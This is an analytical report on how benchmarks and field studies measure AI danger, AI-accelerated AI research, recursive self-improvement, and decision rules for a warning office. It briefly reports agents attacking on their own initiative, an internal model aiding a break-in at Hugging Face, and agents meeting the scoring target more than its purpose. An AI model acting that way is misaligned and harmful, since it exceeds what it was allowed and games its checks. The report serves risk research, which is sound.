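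### Matching the evidence to the danger

Cybersecurity and biology differ mainly in how much of the harmful act a test can include. In cybersecurity, the AI can directly attack a simulated network that runs the same kinds of software as a real one. A virology question leaves out the manual work a person must do to turn the answer into results. The more a danger depends on people's manual work, skill and equipment, the less we can learn about it from a benchmark.

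| Danger | What it needs | Most informative evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker breaks into a network | One capable system and one user | Simulated attacks, with and without a person helping |
| AI agents attack on their own initiative | One capable system | The developer's records of how its agents behave |
| Ordinary attacks multiply | Cheap systems and many attackers | Incident reports and the cost of an attack |
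| A novice makes a dangerous virus | One user, a laboratory and manual skill | Trials in a physical laboratory |

None of these rows depends on national productivity or a developer's revenue. Automated AI research would also need little outside adoption, because a developer can use it internally. Large gains from AI at work would still be evidence of real ability.

For biology, the most informative evidence is also slow to arrive. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. An office that relied only on such trials would always be judging systems at least half a year old. Until someone publishes a trial of current models, the office has to use the biology benchmarks, knowing that in the summer of 2025 their scores implied more help for novices than researchers measured in the laboratory.

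## Is AI speeding up AI research?

In AI research, the feared event is itself a gain in productivity, whereas a break-in at a hospital network can do great harm without changing anyone's productivity. If AI makes its developers much faster at building better AI, each new system could speed up work on the next one. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system would build its own successor without human help. Even smaller gains would leave everyone else less time to prepare. If the pace of progress doubles, a system that the hospital office expects in a year arrives in six months.

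Field evidence from inside the leading AI companies therefore measures this danger directly. National statistics can't replace it, because there are too few AI researchers to change national averages noticeably. But the companies collect most of this evidence themselves and decide how much to publish.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the company's figures on code and experiments. Globaïa, a website that charts data on AI, reports its monthly ratings of how much research work Claude does. OpenAI published its own figures in September 2026.

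| Measure | Company | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026, from low single digits before February 2025 | Lines merged into the company's code that it can trace to Claude |
| Code per engineer | Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Merged lines per day |
| Speed-up of training code | Anthropic | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | How much faster a small training program runs after Claude rewrites it |
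| Work that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Work in which Claude does most of a task from a general request |
| Agent workdays | OpenAI | 3.1 for each human workday in mid-August 2026 | Agents' total running time, in eight-hour days |
| "Research intern" | OpenAI | Goal reached by September 2026 | Well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days |

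Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it can't trace all the code Claude wrote, and people didn't type all of the remaining lines by hand. But AI could write all of a company's code without speeding the company up, if people spent the time they saved on checking that code.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa argues that it still implies researchers' output has more than doubled, provided each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His own work on METR's first trial gives reason to doubt the condition, because programmers in that trial wrote more lines with AI but took longer. If Anthropic's new code is twice as wordy as the old, the eightfold rise shrinks to fourfold.

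The 52-fold speed-up is effectively a benchmark result. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program is, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a gain in real training. It is more useful for comparing one version of Claude with the next.

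To find the share of work that Claude leads, Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and used Claude-based ratings to score each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). When Claude "leads" a task, a person still supervises, corrects and approves the work, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). No task was fully automated in August.

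The ratings were identical to those of Anthropic's staff 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time. People evidently disagree about the line between "collaborates" and "leads", so the exact figure of 26% deserves little weight. The ratings were within one level of the staff's 97% of the time, but a one-level error can turn "collaborates" into "leads". Part of the rise could therefore come from the rater scoring the same work slightly higher each month.

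OpenAI's definition of a research intern also allows a lot of human help. Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The 3.1 agent workdays measure only running time, which can include whole days spent on mistakes.

OpenAI also reports that its researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help. It says that attendance has fallen at several teams' help sessions and that one team has stopped holding them. These changes suggest that researchers find the agents' answers at least somewhat useful.

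Staff estimates are weaker evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In October, staff reported a twelvefold gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on such a survey in a risk report, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automates it.

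### Where researchers still do better than AI

Anthropic has let AI agents run a research project from start to finish, on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the project's scale, 0% is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% is the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

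The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Like the code that maintainers rejected after it passed SWE-bench's tests, the agents' work met the stated target better than it served the purpose behind it.

Anthropic tried to measure research judgment more directly. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, shown how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. With only 129 moments, that 13-percentage-point rise is only just larger than chance would normally produce.

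Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgment than researchers. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

In its map of AI research work, Epoch AI rates writing code and launching training runs as work that AI already leads. It rates choosing what to work on and dividing up computing power as still at the lowest level of AI involvement, where AI helps people think and people decide. Epoch calls these ratings best guesses.

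### From lines of code to research progress

A company can get most of its code from AI while its research speeds up only a little. Suppose a team needs 20 working days to test one idea for improving a model. It spends six days writing code, four waiting for the experiment to run, four analysing the results, and six choosing the idea and reviewing the work.

AI then writes nearly all of the code, cutting coding from six days to one. It also halves the analysis time, but running the experiment on the same chips and making decisions take people as long as before. Each idea now takes 13 days instead of 20, so the team tests 1.54 times as many ideas in a year.

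Progress rises by less than that. The team was already testing its most promising ideas, so the additional ones may be worth only half as much on average. Research then advances

1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 1.27

times as fast. The gap between 1.54 and 1.27 resembles the gap between speed uplift and value uplift. At this company, AI could write 90% of the code, speed up a test program fiftyfold and lead a quarter of the work, and progress would still be only 27% faster.

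The slowest steps limit the pace of AI research, as they do in other software work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. OpenAI expects researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it names computing power as another constraint.

Removing one of these limits could have a large effect. If AI also halved the six days of choosing and reviewing, an idea would take ten days and the team could test twice as many ideas as it originally did. The share of code that AI writes might hardly change.

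### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

The most important measurement is how fast the AI systems themselves improve. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

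Neither organization has a method that can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was accurate, but readers could not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to a doubling.

METR then made its own estimate, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It had access to internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

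The main numerical evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, from about 15 points a year before October 2025 to about 29 points a year since. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train the models as the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, mostly from helping researchers rather than working alone, but says this share is very uncertain.

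If AI accounts for a share a of the speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the total pace has risen by a factor T, the factor due to AI alone is

T^a

With METR's central figures this gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. AI Futures, the forecasting group, reached a similar figure of about 1.7.

| Total pace compared with before | Pace due to AI alone, at a share of 80% |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 times |
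| 1.4 times | 1.31 times |
| 2 times | 1.74 times |
| 3 times | 2.41 times |

Anthropic's statement in August and METR's finding in November can therefore both be true. Progress may be twice as fast as before even though AI alone has not doubled it. If AI's share is 80%, AI alone would have doubled the pace only if the total pace had risen 2.4-fold, a figure within METR's range.

METR's estimate may have weaknesses besides the index's reliance on easily checked tasks. The acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR added other companies' models to the trend. That figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, because some of its rise was then catching up. But 1.4 is too low if the rivals' older models were trained more narrowly for such tests, which would have inflated their early scores. Infobae also reports METR's caveat that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have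 been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

The estimate also depends heavily on models that nobody outside the company can test. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. This may be why Epoch's public trend of 14 points a year has looked steady.

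Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

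The evidence shows that AI's gains extend beyond writing code, but whether AI has doubled the pace of progress remains open. METR staff and Anthropic disagree mainly about how to treat such a close result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, also at METR, thinks Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has been crossed.

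### A single jump or a loop

A doubled pace could stay where it is or keep rising. A simple model shows the difference. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research once, and the better systems that result add a further r doublings. The next systems add r² doublings, and so on. If r is less than 1, the pace eventually settles after

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

doublings in total. With r = 0.5, the total is two doublings, so research ends up four times as fast as before AI.

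| r | Pace after the first gain | After the second | After the third | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | No limit in the model |

Better AI raises r by helping researchers more. But r falls if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research has to wait for chips or human decisions. The value of r would change over time, so a loop that starts with r at 1 or above could still slow down if one of these limits became severe.

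All three rows of the table begin with the same doubled pace, so we can't tell from METR's finding which row applies. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

If the pace stays doubled, AI will make about two years' worth of progress in 2027 at the old rate, but AI Futures' model projects four to five years' worth if each gain speeds up the next. After METR's report, all six AI Futures forecasters expected that 2027 would see an AI system that could do all of an AI company's coding and match its best people in choosing research directions.

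Three months earlier, even the most bullish of the six had given less than a 4% chance to a pace as fast as METR's estimate. They were right to change their minds given better evidence, but they call the new analysis highly preliminary, and it relies on one evaluator's judgment of one company. Writers at the publication Scheme, whom Globaïa cites, argue that one larger training run could have caused a single jump. If the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect AI far beyond human ability around 2030 instead of 2027.

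Scores since then have not settled the question. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on Epoch's public index in November, up from 166 for the leading models in late October. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, an eight-point gain would take about seven months. But Epoch recalculates the whole scale when it adds models, so some of the difference may be an adjustment. A single high score is also as consistent with a one-time jump as with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

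### The earliest trustworthy warning

The share of code that AI writes rose early, but it doesn't measure progress, and at over 80% it has little room left to rise. The share of work that AI leads is a better signal, especially if Anthropic published a separate figure for choosing research directions. But AI rates the work, so outsiders would have to check a sample of the ratings.

The most trustworthy measure is how fast a company's newest models improve on a fixed set of hard tests, provided the data include unreleased models and records of the computing power used to train them. This measures the results of research rather than the amount of activity, and it doesn't depend on staff guessing how much AI helps them. METR would still need harder tests of judgment to tell whether the speed-up extends beyond well-specified tasks.

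Even with this measure, it takes months to recognize an acceleration from 15 to 29 points a year. After three months, the difference is only about 3.5 points, little more than the few points by which scores can shift when Epoch recalculates its index. After six months, the difference is seven points, which is easier to recognize, but by then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old rate.

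Someone who can see only released models has to wait longer for new scores. Anthropic finished training one of the unreleased models in July, according to The Indian Express, and had still not released it when METR published its report in November. The hospital office's scores would have been at least three months out of date.

Repeating METR's timed comparison of two Claude versions could give an earlier but rougher signal than the main trend. If a company let METR run the comparison with each new internal model, on several kinds of research task, a sudden rise in how much AI helps with research could show up within days of the end of training. Researchers could then check that result against the main trend over the following months.

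Only people with access to unreleased models can make either measurement. The companies have that access, but they also have products and shares to sell. METR is more independent, but it needs the companies' permission to return. Bodkin and colleagues point out that an evaluator who depends on voluntary access has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. METR has published an unwelcome finding, though, and its disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold is some evidence of its independence.

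Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. If two evaluators separately examined the same confidential records, the public could compare their conclusions without seeing the methods that Anthropic wants to keep from its competitors.

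## How can a delay be told apart from an overstatement?

Few people can see the records that METR saw at Anthropic. Everyone else has to use public evidence to work out why benchmark scores and field evidence disagree. The small effects on productivity today could reflect either a delay or an overstatement.

### The case for a delay

The forecasting group AI Futures expects the delay to end quickly. Its scenario *AI 2027* starts from AI's abilities in 2025 and leads to automated AI research and very rapid progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, groups it with other scenarios that expect AI to spread fast once it is good enough. People who hold this view argue that today's AI spreads slowly because it relies on people to fit it into their work. More capable AI could adapt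 to a company's habits, learn on the job and remove obstacles to its own use. Progress could also speed up inside AI companies before they release the results, so small effects elsewhere would not be a reason to doubt that progress.

Economists who study general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, also expect a delay, but because firms have to reorganize first, as in the J-curve. In their view, the gains can appear even if AI stops improving.

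The delay explanation would be in trouble if firms had used capable AI for years, had reorganized around it, and still gained little.

### The case for an overstatement

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts the capability itself. His 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* is about the method behind today's AI systems. Sarma and colleagues place him at the sceptical end of a group that thinks AI needs new methods as well as more computing power. Some critics argue that current systems lack a working model of the world and can't reason reliably about causes. Such a system can produce a fluent answer by matching patterns in its training data, then fail on a problem that looks unfamiliar. A benchmark of familiar problems wouldn't reveal this weakness, but people using the system at work would keep running into it.

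Other critics question construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its name suggests. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was meant to measure expert knowledge. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts. But Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 guessed missing answer options 57% of the time. Someone who knows medicine still wouldn't know how a missing option was worded, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the test during training.

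Progress since 2022 counts against a literal reading of Marcus's title. Memorization is also not an easy explanation for how GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network, which had no planted route. A more defensible version of the overstatement explanation is that scores exaggerate how much useful work AI can do reliably. The best evidence against that version would be consistent success on tasks unlike anything in the training data, judged by people who need the results. Sarma and colleagues consider the design of tests that separate real generalization from sophisticated pattern-matching an unsolved problem.

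### The case that they answer different questions

METR describes benchmarks as "one piece of evidence" about AI's effect on the world and does not reject them as a way to compare systems. But SWE-bench tests a system working alone, while a field study measures how much it helps people at work.

Missing finishing touches don't explain the whole gap in METR's maintainer study. Even when METR counted a change as successful if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the AI systems scored only about half as high as on the automated tests.

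People can use this explanation to excuse any mismatch after the event. To make it testable, someone has to say in advance which work resembles which benchmark. The gap should then be small for work that resembles its benchmark and large for work that doesn't. If it is equally large for both, the explanation is wrong.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on all three explanations in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took time to change the world. They also argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods, which people often mistake for progress in applications. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law far more than a lawyer's practical skills.

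In slides on the essay, Narayanan divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, individuals start to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. Progress can be slow at any stage. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage, and a poor product can slow the later stages even if the model scores well.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They don't see a disappointing new model as support for their view or a breakthrough as a challenge to it, so benchmark scores can do little to confirm or refute it.

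Their evidence is that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. They also say that a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made "eerily accurate" technical predictions, but that its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. This is only one forecaster's record, but it shows that someone can be right about capability and wrong about its effects.

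Narayanan and Kapoor have since said they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. Developers can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, who then have to decide immediately whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made adoption slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they later co-wrote a paper that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. The distinction matters because a system that gets 90% of tasks right is still hard to use if nobody can predict which 10% it will get wrong.

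They also accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is a reason to be less confident of this, although people still direct most of the research there.

They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, so either result could count against them. According to the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would also change his view if a general-purpose assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, though people could easily disagree about whether an assistant had met that standard. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts their points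 about benchmarks and slow adoption but argues that they understate AI's impact.

For a warning system, the most doubtful part of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. OpenAI was still testing its internal research model when the model helped break into Hugging Face. They could reply that letting a model run code already counts as deployment, but in that case slow adoption by firms offers little protection.

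### Four tests

The three explanations predict different results in four kinds of study.

| Test | Delay | Overstatement | Different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model fixed while people use it more | Gains grow with practice and reorganization | Gains stay small | Gains depend on the kind of work |
| Repeat a field study with newer models | Gains grow, but later than scores | Gains grow much less than scores | Gains grow most on work like the benchmark |
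| Give people models of different strength | Little difference until people adapt | Little difference | Stronger models help most on work like the benchmark |
| Study places with few obstacles to adoption | Large gains early | Small gains | Large gains only on work like the benchmark |

On the first test, output at the company studied by He and colleagues rose as developers used AI more. This fits a delay, but new models arrived during the same months. On the second, METR's repeated trial suggests that the 2025 slowdown has mostly gone. This counts against a pure overstatement, but METR has no reliable figure for the gain. On the fourth, AI has made a large difference on AISI's simulated networks and probably in Anthropic's research. Much of that work resembles benchmark tasks, so the results fit both the delay explanation and the different-questions explanation.

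### Comparing 13 models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomized trial of the third kind. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, most of them recruited through the online platform Prolific. A screening survey excluded about 90% of applicants, and 79% of those who passed had at least three years' experience. Participants worked on tasks from their own profession, which took 26 minutes on average. One task for data analysts was to decide from test results whether an online grocer should adopt a new checkout page.

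Each participant was randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of 13 models. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable result and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it 5 or more out of 7.

In Merali's headline results, access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81.3% and grades by 0.6 points. The simple averages in the appendix show a smaller rise in earnings of 50%, from $0.98 a minute without AI to $1.47 with it. Merali's percentage is higher because it uses a baseline of $0.69, which comes from a statistical adjustment for profession and task. The average time per task fell by only 6%, from about 1,600 seconds to 1,500, with a margin of error ranging from a 22% decrease to a 9% increase.

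Average earnings per minute can rise sharply while average time hardly changes, because a few very quick results can greatly raise the earnings average. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes to earn $15, or $0.50 a minute. With AI, one finishes in 10 minutes, earning $1.50 a minute, and the other takes 45 minutes, earning $0.33. Their average earnings per minute rise by 83%, but their average time falls by only 8%.

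Merali's main claim is that each year of progress in AI models cuts the time for a task by about 8%. Merali fitted a line relating task times to each model's release date, measured in months since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and counted people without AI as month zero. This mixes the effect of having any AI with the effect of having a newer model. If every model, old or new, cut a 30-minute task to 25 minutes, the line would still slope downward because the people at month zero would take longer than the AI users at later dates.

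Comparing only AI users avoids this problem. Among them, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the 95% range runs from 16% less to 6% more. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly improvement to computing power and the rest to better methods, but that split depends on the same uncertain estimate. The trial therefore doesn't establish that stronger models save people more time, though it can't rule out a useful improvement.

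The gains also depended on the kind of work. AI raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing. On tasks that took several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34 a minute and could have been due to chance. This seems to support the different-questions explanation, but participants had only a text chatbot with few tools. Current agents might do much better on those multi-step tasks.

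The grades gave a clearer result. For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had AI models produce answers on their own, and experts graded these by the same standard. The models' grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they used. They improved the weak models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse. Merali had only about ten graded answers per model, so the averages for single models are rough. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the rising grades of models working alone and the flat grades of people using them.

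A benchmark built from these tasks would have shown rapid progress, while a field study of the same tasks would have found no improvement in quality from one model to the next. Overstatement doesn't explain this gap well, because the experts judged both kinds of answer by the same standard. The gap is a delay if people would eventually learn to leave good answers alone, but if they would keep changing them, the model's score and the team's score measure different things. The trial can't show which would happen, because participants had only one practice attempt before the main task. It also provides little evidence about projects that last days, because its tasks took 20 to 60 minutes.

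### From task gains to the economy

Merali then estimates that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years, by putting larger gains into Acemoglu's formula:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

The first number is the share of work that AI could affect, the second is the average gain in productivity that Merali projects for that work, and the third is labour's share of the cost. Merali assumes that AI will be cheap enough for firms to use it on all of this work, whereas Acemoglu assumes 23%. Acemoglu's formula also uses a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker whose productivity rises by 175.1% produces about 2.75 times as much per hour, so each task costs about 64% less in labour. With both changes, the result is

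0.199 × 0.23 × 0.64 × 0.57 ≈ 0.017

or 1.7% over ten years, less than a tenth of Merali's estimate, even though the gain per task is the same in both calculations.

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues conclude that nobody has a tested model linking AI's technical abilities to their effects on society. They consider even the first step, from coding ability to programmers' productivity, hard to predict. A useful model might predict how much a ten-point rise on Epoch's index would add to the output of a certain kind of firm within a year. Its developers would then have to test the prediction on firms whose data they had not used to build the model. The review's conclusion calls for some caution because language models drafted most of the text, though human researchers checked it. Merali's 20% figure also illustrates how much such forecasts depend on untested assumptions.

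### Why no single test is decisive

AI models improve while researchers are still studying them. If a field study takes nine months and time horizons double every four months, horizons grow nearly fivefold before the results appear. A small productivity gain in the study could then mean that benchmarks overstate AI's ability or that the models studied were too old. Sarma and colleagues add that most productivity studies have tested tools well behind the best available.

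Researchers could repeat a study more quickly, but they need people willing to work without AI, and METR had trouble finding them. METR's later pilot compared two AI models instead, which avoids most refusals but doesn't measure the total gain from AI.

Several causes also act at once. Suppose a firm gets a better model and reorganizes its work in the same year, and its output rises by 30%. The firm can't tell from that number alone which change was responsible, but it could find out by randomly assigning teams to get the new model, reorganize, do both, or do neither. If each change alone added 5% and the two together added 30%, most of the gain would come from the combination. The old model would have been too weak to produce that gain, however long the firm waited, and the new model would have looked overrated in teams that had not reorganized.

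Few firms would want to withhold a better model from some of their teams for a year, and developers often release a replacement sooner than that. Sarma and colleagues think the dispute over how fast AI will spread may last until far more capable systems face the same obstacles, or until someone has a better theory of which abilities would overcome them.

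## What should a warning system do while the signals disagree?

When an AI system has a high benchmark score but a weak field result, the hospital office may have to decide whether to warn hospitals before researchers settle whether AI's effects are late or its benchmark scores overstate its abilities. To decide, the office needs to estimate how likely the danger is and how much worse missing a real danger would be than raising a false alarm. All numbers in the example below are invented.

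### Combining the two signals

Before any test, the office thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system can break into hospital networks without human help. The system then does very well on a benchmark of simulated attacks. The office judges that a system with this ability would score so well 80% of the time. A system without it would do so 20% of the time, perhaps because it had trained on similar networks. The score is therefore four times likelier if the danger is real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the new chance as

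p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

where p is the chance before the evidence, a is how likely the evidence is if the danger is real, and b is how likely it is if not. Here the result is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%.

Companies that hospitals pay to test their defences then report from the field that the AI has hardly changed how often they break in. If the system came out three months ago, the office would expect such a report almost regardless of whether the ability is real, because most of these companies have barely tried it. After two years they would have had time to learn the system and change their methods, so a weak result would be surprising if the ability were real.

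| Age of the capability | Chance of a weak result if the danger is real | If it is not | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Two years | 30% | 95% | 24% |

The same field result barely changes the estimate in one case and halves it in the other. Even the lower estimate is slightly above the original 20%, because the benchmark score multiplied the odds by four and the field result divided them by only about three. The office should write down its likelihoods before the field result comes in, since anyone who dislikes the result could otherwise claim afterwards to have expected it.

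### When to act

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, both measured against what the right decision would have cost. If the chance of danger is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·F and staying silent has an expected cost of p·M. Acting is cheaper when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one third, so the office should act on the three-month-old capability, at 49%, but not on the two-year-old one, at 24%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10% and the office should act on both. The decision on the two-year-old capability changes when a miss is about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

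A weak field result is therefore not always enough to justify silence, even when it is informative. With the 10% threshold, the office would need a second two-year result as weak as the first to justify silence, which would lower the chance to about 9%. The second result would also have to be independent, because another survey of the same companies would mostly repeat the errors of the first.

The ratio of M to F is hard to agree on. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues give the argument for assuming that misses do more harm than false alarms. If dangerous AI arrives early, the harm from being unprepared could be severe, while testing capacity built too soon keeps its value. They also give the opposing argument that rules introduced too early can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can discourage research, a loss nobody will ever be able to count. These harms are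 spread out and delayed, so people tend to underweight them. Assuming that misses do more harm can also justify almost any precaution. If M is 999 times F, the threshold is 0.1% and the office would have to act on nearly every rumour.

Restricting an attack tool can also take it away from defenders. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to discover 81 serious vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model also helped write working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux. Keeping such a model from everyone would have left those flaws for somebody else to find, and F should include that harm.

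### The cost of waiting

The office could wait for better field evidence, but the systems would keep improving in the meantime. Output at He and colleagues' company was still climbing after ten months, and in that time horizons that double every four months grow by a factor of

2^(10/4) ≈ 5.7

If a ten-month study began with a system that could handle two-hour tasks, the best systems could handle tasks of more than eleven hours by the time the results arrived. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks that systems can handle would grow 2.7-fold during the study.

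Written assessments go out of date just as fast. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI models had limited ability to carry out complex operational tasks on their own in security-related fields. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network.

An old field result can still help the office interpret the next benchmark score, though it can't replace a test of the new system. Suppose several earlier systems also scored well, but companies that had years to use them gained almost nothing. The office should then treat the next high score as weaker evidence, perhaps twice as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, rather than four times as likely. The score would then raise the estimated chance of danger from 20% to 33%, rather than to 50%.

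### Credibility, guesswork and contaminated tests

Hospitals that disconnect their networks for nothing may ignore the next warning. The office can add this loss to the cost of a false alarm. Suppose it expects one more real danger of the same size, and each false alarm lowers the share of hospitals that would heed that warning by d. The full cost of a false alarm is then

F + d·M

With d at 10%, the threshold rises from 33% to 38% when a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and from 10% to 17% when it is nine times as bad. None of the four decisions changes. The drop would have to be just over 20 percentage points to reverse one of them, the decision to act on the two-year-old capability. The office would have to guess the size of the drop, but it can probably make the drop smaller by publishing the probability behind each warning. Hospitals that heard "one chance in two" have less reason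 to feel misled if no attack comes. Missing a real attack would also damage the office's credibility.

A more basic objection is that every input is a guess. With a prior chance of 5%, the final figures would be 17% for the new capability and 6% for the old one. With a prior of 40%, they would be 72% and 46%. Changes of this size can reverse the decision, so the formula can't settle a dispute between people who start with very different estimates, but it can help them find where they disagree. One official may doubt the benchmark while another thinks a week without networks would endanger patients, and each would need different evidence to change their mind. In all these versions, a weak result about a three-month-old capability barely changes the estimate.

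Contaminated benchmarks raise the chance of a high score when the ability isn't there. If training on leaked answers raised that chance from 20% to 50%, a high score would be only 1.6 times as likely if the danger were real as if it weren't. The final probabilities would fall to 27% and 11%. The office would then stay silent in both cases if a miss were twice as bad as a false alarm, but would still act in both if a miss were nine times as bad.

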